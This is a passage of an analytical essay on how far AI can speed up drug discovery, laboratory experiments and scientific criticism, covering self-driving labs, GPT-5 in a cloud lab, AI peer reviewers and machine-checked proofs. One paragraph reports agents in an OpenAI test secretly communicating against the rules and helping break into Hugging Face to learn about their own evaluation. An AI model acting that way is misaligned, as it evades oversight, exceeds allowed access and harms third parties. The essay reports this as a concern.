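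Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a drug industry blog for the journal Science, had already answered an earlier version of this claim in a 2025 post called "End Disease". He argues that new medicines are slow and scarce because most candidates fail in people, not because molecules are hard to design. The target turns out not to matter or the drug does harm that nobody foresaw, and an AI can't look up facts about human biology that nobody has discovered.

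Both men can be right. If Hassabis means the time needed to find a candidate, Zhavoronkov's figure of 9 to 18 months suggests that the industry is nearly there. Lowe's reply doesn't refute that claim, but it does show that a rapid end to disease doesn't follow from faster design. In the invented 11-year timetable, instant design would save at most 36% of the time.

They disagree more deeply about whether AI can find out which targets matter, and Lowe's argument is weaker here. Some people are born with a genetic variant that changes the activity of a particular protein, and researchers can check whether those people get a disease more or less often than others. The newsletter deepphenotype cites a 2024 study by Minikel and colleagues, which found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when this kind of evidence supported the target. Existing data may therefore contain some of the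 missing facts, and AI could help to find them without waiting for new trials.

### How far better experiments loosen the limit

Amodei puts most of his hope in new tools, which can reveal things that no number of older experiments would have shown. He also hopes that AI will develop cell and animal tests, or even simulations, that predict human responses more accurately. On Scannell and Bosley's analysis, predictive accuracy is the right thing to improve. Researchers could begin by checking a new test against drugs they already know succeeded or failed in people, though for a disease with no successful drugs they would have little to check it against.

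His other main reply is that AI could run many experiments at once, even if some still have to wait for others. For example, if a project has three rounds of experiments with ten options in each, a laboratory that picks the best option after every round needs 30 experiments and three rounds of waiting, while testing every combination at once takes 1,000 experiments but only one round.

Running many experiments in parallel to avoid later rounds could be very worthwhile with cells and robots, but it is impractical with patients, because 1,000 trials the size of rentosertib's would need 320,000 people with the disease. Parallel experiments also can't replace a later round if nobody can think of what to test in it until the earlier results come in.

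Amodei responds that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Detecting a small benefit takes a large trial. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect Insilico is planning for would need about 80 patients instead of 320. At the same pace, the company could enrol them in six and a half months instead of 26. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months.

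This argument works well for drugs that are spectacularly effective, but it has limits. Patients would still have to take rentosertib for 52 weeks. Detecting rare harms also takes many patients, however effective the drug is. To have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people. The vaccine trials also finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease.

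Amodei's compressed century of 5 to 10 years depends heavily on this argument. He assumes that developing a drug could take about a year, which would leave time for a few attempts. At the 2025 median of ten years, a drug that entered trials the day powerful AI arrived would reach patients just as the compressed century ended. His case is strong for laboratory biology, where researchers can add experiments and replace bad tests. For medicines, it requires AI to produce much more effective drugs than today's. The Phase II results so far give no sign of that, although they come from much weaker AI than he has in mind.

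Drugs against ageing are the hardest case, since the process they treat takes decades. Amodei thinks the greatest need may be a reliable early measurement of how fast a person is ageing. Researchers could test such a measurement on blood samples frozen decades ago. But they would still have to wait to find out whether a drug that improves the measurement also makes people live longer.

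## Automated laboratories and simulation as a reply

Many experiments take only hours, but laboratories lose much of their time preparing samples, deciding what to try, and waiting until morning for somebody to start the next run. The main technical reply to the experimental bottleneck is to have machines do all of this work.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment, robots run it, and the result informs the next choice. The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) divides such a laboratory into digital tools, which make predictions and propose experiments, and automated hardware, which runs the experiments. A cloud laboratory is largely automated, and its customers operate the instruments remotely by sending instructions. It doesn't have to choose the experiments, but if an AI sends the instructions and reads the results, the AI and the cloud laboratory together make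 a self-driving laboratory.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a laboratory wants a material that conducts lithium ions well, and its best so far scores 10. A statistical model uses the existing results to predict the score of every untested recipe. It also gives each prediction an uncertainty, which is larger for recipes unlike any the laboratory has tried.

A rule then picks the next recipe. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the record if a failure to beat it counts as zero. For a predicted score μ, an uncertainty σ and a record f, it equals

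(μ − f)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. Three invented recipes show how the rule works:

| Recipe | Predicted score | Chance of beating 10 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.2 ± 0.5 | 66% | 0.32 |
| B | 9 ± 3 | 37% | 0.76 |
| C | 9.8 ± 0.1 | 2% | 0.001 |

The rule picks B, even though B will probably fall short of the record and A will probably beat it. A can only beat the record by a little, while B might score 12 or 13.

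Robots weigh, mix and heat the powders for B, and an instrument measures a disappointing 8.5. The model then lowers its predictions for similar recipes and narrows their uncertainty. The prediction for a recipe close to B might go from 9 ± 3 to 8.6 ± 0.8, which cuts that recipe's expected improvement to about 0.01. A is now the best choice, so the robots make it next.

A rule that uses a model to choose experiments depends on that model being roughly right. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, point to simulation studies in which choosing experiments at random worked better than using a theory to choose them, which is a risk when the theory is wrong. They also note that these methods search a set of experiments that people have already defined, while new lines of research often need a kind of experiment outside that set.

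### From Adam to the A-Lab

Self-driving laboratories predate the current excitement about AI. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, the computer scientist Ross King describes an early one called Adam. It was a collection of freezers, incubators and robot arms that would fill a small office cubicle, and it could start about 1,000 yeast cultures a day. Adam searched for the genes that code for certain yeast enzymes. For one enzyme, it looked up a rat gene with the same function, found three similar genes in yeast, and grew yeast strains that each lacked one of them.

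Adam's software gave every hypothesis a probability and every experiment a price, based on the chemicals it used, and searched for the cheapest way to eliminate all but one hypothesis. Adam confirmed 20 hypotheses by its own experiments. King's team checked them and found that 12 were new to science, seven were already known and one appeared to be wrong. The new discoveries were modest but real. Adam couldn't run unattended for weeks at a time, because its hardware and software often broke down and needed a technician. Its successor, Eve, screened drugs and found that triclosan, an ingredient of toothpaste, might help against malaria.

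The team behind the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, made a much bigger claim in November 2023. The lab's robots mix and bake powders, and software reads the X-ray pattern of the product and adjusts the recipe if the intended material hasn't formed. According to Chemistry World, the team reported that the A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

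Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was new. They found that the software had misidentified most of them, partly because different crystals can have very similar X-ray patterns, and that the rest were already known.

In a later *Author Correction*, the A-Lab's team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) say that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, leaving four inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data.

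The critics clearly won the argument about novelty, but the one about identification is less settled, because a reanalysis assessed by outside reviewers upheld most of the software's conclusions. Nobody disputes that the robots could do the physical work. The problems were in interpreting the results and in treating a compound as new because a database didn't list it. King's team had checked Adam's findings against existing knowledge before calling them new.

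The A-Lab is still running, and Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that it now performs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, though this doesn't measure how fast it makes discoveries. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

### How many experiments the software saves

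Automation can help a laboratory by reducing the number of experiments it needs, letting it run more of them each day, or making each one cheaper. The evidence is best for reducing the number needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 111 studies, only 40% of which tried to measure how well their system performed. Among those that reported how many experiments they saved, the median self-driving laboratory needed one-sixth as many as the method it was compared with, and the reductions ranged from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 100.

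A sixfold saving is impressive, but most of the studies compared the software with choosing experiments at random, which no competent chemist does. Most also had the software search a table of old results instead of running new experiments.

A harder test compared an optimiser with 50 expert chemists at raising the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable conditions. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser had overtaken them on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In another comparison, where only temperature could be adjusted, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. Software seems to help most when many conditions can be varied at once.

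In the hypothetical battery laboratory, AI had already cut a study to 40 days, 30 of which were the technician's work. If the study needed a sixth as many samples, the technician's work would take five days and the whole study 15. Reducing the number of samples by a factor of only 1.3 would shorten the study to 33 days.

Most of these optimisers are fairly simple statistical programs. Language models know much more chemistry, but they haven't always used experimental results well. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu gave several open-source models shuffled results in place of the true ones. The models did no worse, which suggests that they had been ignoring the results. Those models were much weaker than today's. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* tested newer ones, including GPT-5,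 and found that combining a language model with a statistical optimiser beat the optimiser alone, particularly early in the search. This fits the result with the 50 chemists, since background knowledge is most useful before there is much data. In 2026, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues in Liverpool tested language models in a real catalysis search and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*.

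### GPT-5 in a cloud laboratory

OpenAI argues in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that iteration is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences and that automated laboratories can speed it up. Its evidence is a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs a cloud laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues give the details in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

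Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture containing the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed recipes for the mixture, Ginkgo's machines prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design more. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes. The best one made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 a gram.

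This result is useful, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to GPT-5. The team took the $698 figure from the earlier publication instead of running the old recipe alongside the new ones, and they did not give a conventional optimiser the same number of experiments. Halfway through, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to the paper describing the record recipe. Performance then jumped, and nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

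The extract and the DNA also made up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost. Ginkgo's procedure, not GPT-5, set the amounts of both, at lower levels than in the old recipe. The published figures imply that the cost of a litre of soup fell by 23%, mostly because of these lower levels, while the protein made per litre rose by 27%. GPT-5 contributed mixtures that gave more protein despite using less extract, with help from the better extract and DNA. One of its recipes worked less well for other proteins, producing easily visible amounts of only six out of twelve.

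The project's speed came almost entirely from doing many things at once. A typical reaction still took 20 hours, and the project went through only six rounds of design in six months.

### What a cloud laboratory can and can't do

Each of Ginkgo's carts holds one instrument, such as a liquid dispenser, a centrifuge, an incubator or a plate reader. Robot arms and a track carry plastic plates with hundreds of wells from one cart to the next. A customer, whether a person or an AI, can therefore order only experiments that fit in the plates and use those instruments. Pressing battery powders into pellets, for example, would need different equipment.

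Software checked every order before the machines ran it, for example to make sure the volumes were allowed and the reagents were in stock. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had basic design faults. In one, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells.

People wrote the robots' procedures, prepared the reagents, grew and broke open the bacteria, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also handled the small tubes in which the recipes performed best, and the 40% saving comes from tests in those tubes. When the laboratory was busy, some reactions sat in the incubator for 30 hours instead of 20.

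At the best recipe's price, the ingredients for a single reaction cost less than three cents, so those for the project's nearly 150,000 measurements would have cost about $4,000. A customer would also have to pay for plates, machines and staff. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables cost automated laboratories more than staff do. If so, removing the remaining human work might save time without making experiments much cheaper.

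### Building the next procedure

Ginkgo's machines could run 36,000 recipes because every recipe used almost the same procedure. A new procedure usually requires new engineering. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that language models make automated laboratories more flexible but do not remove the need for this engineering. R&D World reports that in a test of AutoLabs, which turns plain-language requests into robot instructions, the robot could fully carry out only two of five experiments.

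In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues try to automate the engineering too. Their AI agents work out what a laboratory is missing, model it on a computer, and develop the robot skills that a new experiment needs. In their October 2026 demonstration, the system prepared and ran a 96-well experiment to make quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. The experiment had 19 robotic stages and included eight hours of heating. People set the goals and approved the plans. This is the most direct attempt so far to solve the problem of the technician, but the team has not yet tested whether reusing the robots' skills reduces the engineering work.

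Google's VERID, which operates a liquid-handling robot, shows why the loop needs good control experiments as well as good robots. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that the system seemed to have found a better molecule during one search, but a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls it a research prototype, and people still check its plans and supervise the robot. Even a sound measurement only establishes what happened, not why. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an AI can run an experiment correctly and then attach an unsupported explanation to the result, and nothing in the loop will catch the mistake.

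Some psychology experiments can be run online. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe a system that studies which sequences of coin flips look random to people. It invents theories, designs an experiment to tell them apart, recruits 40 participants through a website and analyses their answers. Collecting the data took 25 to 48 minutes per experiment. In all three runs, the system found a theory that fitted the data better than simplified versions of four existing theories, though in one run only slightly.

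These studies provide evidence for different gains:

| System | Fewer experiments needed | More experiments per day | Lower cost per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Its rule solved problems more cheaply and quickly than simpler rules | About 1,000 cultures started a day, with no human comparison | Not shown |
| Laboratories reviewed by Adesiji and colleagues | Six times fewer at the median, mostly against random choice | Not measured | Not measured |
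| A-Lab in 2026 | Not shown | Roughly 100 times a person's pace | Not shown |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Not shown | About 200 recipes a day, with no human comparison | Not shown, since the 40% is the cost of the protein |
| AUTO-PSYCH | Not shown | Data from 40 people in under an hour | Not shown |

The first two gains multiply. A laboratory that needs a sixth as many experiments and runs ten times as many per day could finish a search 60 times faster, as long as results come back quickly enough to guide the next choice. None of these studies measures both gains against a competent human team.

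### When simulation can replace an experiment

A good enough simulation would remove the need for robots as well. It needs either equations that describe the system and that a computer can solve, or enough data to train a model to predict the answer without them. The question also has to fall within the range where the equations or the data hold. For example, a model trained on an enzyme's activity between 20°C and 60°C may be excellent at 50°C but useless at 90°C, where the enzyme unfolds. Equations usually remain accurate over a wider range than patterns in data do, but only if they leave out nothing important.

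Engineers know the equations for how solid objects bend and stretch. One team in Adesiji and colleagues' review sought the toughest design for a barrel-shaped structure. It started its self-driving laboratory with results from finite-element analysis, which divides an object into many small pieces and calculates the forces on each. The laboratory then needed only a tenth as many physical tests as the same method without the simulation, and those tests could still reveal the simulation's errors.

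The A-Lab's targets show how simulation can fail. The calculations used to predict them assigned each atom its own place in a repeating pattern. In real crystals, two elements often share the same places at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixture of their chlorides. Leeman and colleagues think about two thirds of the A-Lab's supposed successes were known disordered materials that had been mistaken for new, ordered ones. The database of predictions left out disorder, which takes a lot of computing to model. Faster calculations of the same kind would only have produced more materials wrongly identified as new. Leeman and colleagues noticed similar problems in the small part of the GNoME predictions they looked at, so some of its 380,000 stable materials may be less new than they seem.

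### Experiments that stay slow

Full automation can remove the delays between the steps of an experiment, but it can't speed up the process being studied. Musslick and colleagues describe WormBot-AI, which can test thousands of treatments a year for their effect on how long worms live. This works because laboratory worms usually live for only a few weeks. Mice live for two or three years, so a robot testing treatments for their effect on mouse lifespan would still have to wait that long. In ecology, drones could count every seedling in a burnt forest each morning, but the trees wouldn't grow back any faster.

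Experiments on people can be very fast or very slow. AUTO-PSYCH gets its answers within an hour because a person takes only seconds to judge a sequence of coin flips. A study of whether a childhood vaccine prevents dementia would take most of a lifetime, whether a person or a machine ran it.

Slow experiments also weaken the best-measured advantage of a self-driving laboratory, because its software saves experiments by waiting for each result before choosing the next. Suppose each result takes a year, and the software needs ten experiments to find a treatment that random choice would find in 60. A laboratory that could run all 60 at once would finish in a year, while one that ran the software's ten choices in sequence would take ten years. As a compromise, the software could choose in batches, and two batches of 20 might find the treatment in two years. But studies of forests or human lifetimes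 may have time for only one batch and money for only a few experiments, so researchers have to choose good experiments without earlier results to learn from.

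## Whether scientific criticism and consensus can be automated

Outside chemists had to work out that none of the A-Lab's compounds was new. Critics who call science a social process think a result becomes knowledge through this kind of work, in which people examine it, argue about it and eventually accept or reject it. In their view, if machines can't do this work, AI could run every experiment and still not have automated science.

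### The community argument

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that science works because of norms that scientists share, not because scientists are unusually honest. These norms require them to judge a claim without regard to who made it, treat findings as common property, keep personal interest out of their judgements, and doubt every claim until the community has tested it. Merton called the last of these organised scepticism.

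Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, asked how so many scientists coordinate their work with nobody in charge. His essay "The Republic of Science" compares them to people assembling a jigsaw together, each watching which pieces the others have just placed. He called this "mutual adjustment". *Science as Collective Sensemaking*, a blog post that builds on his essay, argues that a discovery becomes science only once it changes what the community thinks. Gregor Mendel worked out how organisms inherit traits in the 1860s, but almost nobody noticed until 1900. The post suggests that how fast scientists can absorb new findings may ultimately limit AI's effect on science.

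The philosopher Helen Longino argues that a practice can be both rational and social, and that scientists are rational partly because they criticise one another. Everybody has background assumptions they don't notice, and somebody with different assumptions is more likely to spot them. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists her four conditions for effective criticism. There must be recognised venues for it, critics must appeal to shared public standards, the community must respond to what they say, and qualified people must have equal intellectual authority.

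Some of what a critic needs to know isn't written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone, and that they needed contact with people who had already built one. Collins also studied a dispute over whether the physicist Joseph Weber had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and saw nothing, but this refuted Weber only if their detectors worked, and the obvious test of a detector was whether it picked up the waves. More experiments of the same kind couldn't settle the dispute, so physicists had to judge one another's skill and reasoning.

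The biophysicist Konrad Hinsen applies similar ideas to AI in *Automating science* (2026). He points out that nobody can check more than one or two narrow fields, so scientists rely on a web of trust, much as train passengers rely on engineers, safety laws and inspectors. He imagines a machine that does all of science and answers any question. Experts could inspect it today, but if it did all future research, none would be left in a few decades to vouch for it. People couldn't relearn chemistry from the library either, because chemists pass on much of their skill through apprenticeship. Hinsen adds that nobody proposes such a machine, although Karnofsky's definition of PASTA, read literally, comes close to describing one.

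Put as an argument, the position is roughly this:

1. A claim becomes scientific knowledge only after a community of competent critics has tested it and come to accept it.
2. Such a community needs critics who know the field, who don't all make the same mistakes, and whose conclusions people can understand and challenge.
3. A collection of AI systems lacks at least one of these things.
4. So AI systems can produce candidate findings, but they can't turn them into scientific knowledge by themselves.

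People who accept the argument disagree about what the machines lack, which gives it three versions:

- Machines cannot criticise well.
- Machine critics lack independence, so their agreement is weak evidence.
- Agreement among machines does not give people knowledge, however good and independent the machines are.

Better models could resolve the objection about quality, and a better choice of models might resolve the one about independence. The objection about human knowledge would apply even if the models were perfect.

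### How well machines criticise

Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, argues that AI models know only the world described by their designers' datasets, and that science gets its authority from human values and ways of living. Her main historical example is the double helix of DNA, which she says took nearly a century to reach from early speculation and won a Nobel Prize in 1953. In fact, James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix in 1953, using X-ray evidence, and won the prize in 1962. She is right that discoveries rest on generations of shared work, but a new doctoral student relies on that work just as much. And an AI running a self-driving laboratory gets its data from instruments, as a chemist does.

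In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms that AI agents and the journals' own referees had made of 82 papers, most of them from Nature Communications. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, mattered, and was supported by the evidence. On a score combining all three, GPT-5.2 got 60.0%, while the best-rated human referee for each paper got 48.2%. The agents were limited to five points per paper, whereas the average referee made about nine, so the agents may have gained by leaving out their weaker ones.

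The agents still made more false criticisms than the best human referees. Most of these errors came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of long papers, or exaggerating small faults. Collins's work on lasers suggests that agents would have trouble with conventions, though a model might learn many of them by reading more of the subfield's papers.

Human referees are not a very high standard for AI to match. In 2014 and 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent some papers to two committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that matched a conference's decisions about as well as human committees match each other (69% against 66%, though on different sets of papers). The organisers of the AAAI-26 conference gave authors AI reviews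 alongside human ones, and the survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) found that respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

AI reviewers are also easy to fool. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Human referees probably like polished prose too, but an author can't test twenty drafts on them before submitting, as is possible with an AI reviewer.

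### Agents4Science

The most complete attempt to automate both research and criticism was Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), who ran it, describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Every paper had to have an AI as its main author, though people could be co-authors. Of 315 submissions, 62 were incomplete. Three language models scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6, and the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who could not see the AI reviews. The organisers then weighed both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

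The three models had very different standards:

| AI reviewer | Average score | Average gap from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

A gap of 2.73 is more than half the scale. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that it reported only the favourable results. But the models also identified real mistakes, such as a statistic that differed between the text and a table, and all three flagged one paper whose abstract did not match its contents.

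The AI systems did less well as authors. An automated search flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 56% of the complete submissions. Papers whose human co-authors said that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. These figures imply that about one in eight such papers was accepted, compared with about one in five of the rest.

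The conference showed that AI reviewers can sort papers usefully. It could not show how many good papers they rejected, because the experts read only the papers the models rated highly. People made the final decisions, so the conference did not test whether machines could reach a sound consensus by themselves.

### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose each of five reviewers misses a certain kind of error 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If they are copies of one model that miss the same errors, all five miss it 30% of the time, and the four extra reviews catch nothing the first one missed.

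Real reviewers fall in between. In a simple model, the five act as one reviewer for a fraction c of errors and independently for the rest. The correlation between any two reviewers' mistakes is then c, and the chance that all five miss an error is 0.3c + (1 − c) × 0.3⁵.

| Correlation between mistakes | Chance that all five miss the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 0.39 | 12% |
| 0.56 | 17% |
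| 1 | 30% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the panel 13 times as likely to miss the error. The two larger values in the middle of the table come from experiments. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine AI judges' mistakes was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one if their mistakes had been independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their mistakes was 0.56. By a standard formula, n judges whose mistakes have a correlation of ρ provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these three provide as much as about 1.4 independent judges.

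These judges were mostly comparing chatbot answers, not reviewing science. Some of the answer keys may also have been wrong, in which case accurate judges would all have been marked wrong on the same questions. The results of Kim and colleagues are more relevant. When two AI agents reviewed the same paper, 21% of their criticisms overlapped, compared with 3% for two human referees.

An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more of their mistakes, which suggests that mixing developers should help. It also found that more accurate models shared more mistakes, and by 2026 this second effect may have come to outweigh the first. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many mistakes as models from the same company. Adding five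 weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 judges to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%.

Human scientists aren't independent either, since they read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. But their blind spots seem to differ from the machines'. About a quarter of the problems the AI agents raised in Kim and colleagues' study were ones that no human referee had mentioned. The evidence on independence is therefore a good reason to add AI critics to a human panel rather than replace the humans with them.

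### Institutions for machine researchers

Defenders of automated science can reply that a social process consists of activities that a collection of AI systems could perform. Karnofsky's original description of PASTA included AIs that criticise designs and judge originality. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes BLAZE, a system in which agents take different scientific roles and an unresolved objection sends the project back for revision or another experiment. Yao and colleagues say that their case studies do not establish any general gain in reliability, and warn that agents built on the same model can reach a false consensus.

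AI agents can organise themselves through Polanyi's mutual adjustment without following Merton's norms. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents found a forbidden way to communicate, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about their own evaluation.

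Törnberg thinks that better institutions could supply such norms, and he proposes rules for machine science:

- Whoever runs an agent earns the right to submit papers by having it review other agents' work.
- Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and they record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.
- Editors judge whether a paper is sound separately from whether it is important.
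- Publication is provisional, and a correction carries over to later papers that relied on the mistake.
- People decide the goals of research and the acceptable risks.

He runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that uses several of these rules, but he does not yet report how well they work. He also proposes giving identical populations of agents different rules and measuring which population catches more planted errors. Nobody could do this with human scientists, and it would test the rules much better than arguments based on how human institutions work.

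Such a journal could meet three of Longino's conditions fairly easily. It would provide a venue, publish its standards and require agents to respond to criticism, although an agent that gives way to every objection is not much better than one that ignores them all. Her condition of equal authority is harder to meet. Longino wanted it because people with different assumptions can expose each other's assumptions, and giving a thousand copies of one model equal votes doesn't achieve that. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the rule about model families may not achieve it either.

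Accountability is another difficulty, because an AI referee, unlike a human one, has no reputation to lose if it approves nonsense. Törnberg would hold the people or companies that run the agents responsible. This seems reasonable for a journal, and it resembles how train passengers in Hinsen's example already trust machines.

### A proof that nobody understands

Proof checkers already do some of the criticism that mathematicians would otherwise do themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* contrasts John Stuart Mill's view that criticism improves theories with Karl Popper's view that it eliminates false ones. A checker such as Lean serves Popper's purpose very well, so mathematicians need not trust a proof's author. But it doesn't make an argument clearer or more useful, as Mill wanted.

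On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for mathematics at this level.

The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution" in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, criticising it and reusing its ideas, and that long mechanical verifications never go through this process. They now ask whether the checker for OpenAI's proofs is trustworthy, whether the formal statement means what mathematicians meant, and what use a proof is if nobody can read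 it.

Their worry about the checker has some basis. In the summer of 2026, bugs in Lean let through false proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. A separate checker, Nanoda, missed the same mistakes, much as AI reviewers miss the same errors as each other. But once programmers fix a bug, they can run every old proof through the checker again, which nobody can do with a human referee.

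The meaning of the formal statement is a harder problem. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares two earlier OpenAI results. In May, a model settled the Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, five mathematicians published a short version of the proof that people could follow, and others accepted it within weeks. In August, OpenAI released ten more results with complete Lean proofs, including a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about certain infinite groups. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups used in the counterexample did not satisfy one of the conjecture's conditions. Others attacked the criticism, and the dispute was still going on at the end of the month.

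Kallel and El Louadi, who come from consulting and management rather than mathematics, take no side on the Connes result. They measured how much a person would have to read to check that the ten results mean what they should. The person would have to read only the statements, which took up 55.6 kilobytes compared with 20.6 megabytes for the proofs. However, the statements used 218 definitions of their own instead of those in Lean's shared library, and few people know both Lean and the relevant mathematics well enough to check them. OpenAI's records listed the work as reviewed by AI agents.

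The comparison is suggestive, but the missing human reviewers may not explain the whole difference, because Erdős's problem is about dots on a page and Connes's is about objects that few mathematicians study. Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine could do this check, even in principle. Somebody must put an informal question into formal terms before it can be compared mechanically with a formal statement, and then somebody must check that version too. This argument rules out a proof checker but not a language model, which can read the question in English and judge whether the formal statement matches it, as a mathematician does. Researchers can test how reliable such judgements are and how independent they are of the model that wrote the statement.

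DeMillo and Lipton say that a correct but unreadable proof conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and they compare it to knowing the trillionth digit of pi. Their paper is dated 18 November, two days before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison fits that proof poorly, because knowing that it was verified also settled many other theorems, while knowing the digit settles nothing else.

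Still, mathematicians usually want much more from a proof than one bit. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes "verified" findings from "understood" ones. A community understands a finding when its members can explain it, challenge it and use its methods on new problems without the machine. The paper compares AI proofs with the proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in the 1970s with a computer search too long for anyone to check by hand. Mathematicians came to accept that proof partly because people had designed its strategy. An AI's proof may have no strategy that people can follow.

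Heidari and Mohseni also consider the suggestion that AI systems could count as members of the scientific community. They reply that even then, understanding that only machines had would not let people explain or contest anything. This is the strongest version of the community argument, because it does not depend on AI being bad at science. But it assumes that science is meant to produce human understanding. If "scientific advancement" has to include human understanding, then PASTA by definition can't advance science beyond what people understand. Someone forecasting new medicines can set that definition aside, since doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. Similarly, an AI can reuse the methods in its own proofs whether or not anyone else understands them.

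Human understanding also has a practical use that such a forecaster should care about, which is to help people check AI systems that might fail in a new field or pursue the wrong aims. Because of the independence problem, a check is more useful if it doesn't depend entirely on similar systems, and people who understand the work are one of the few available sources of independent criticism.

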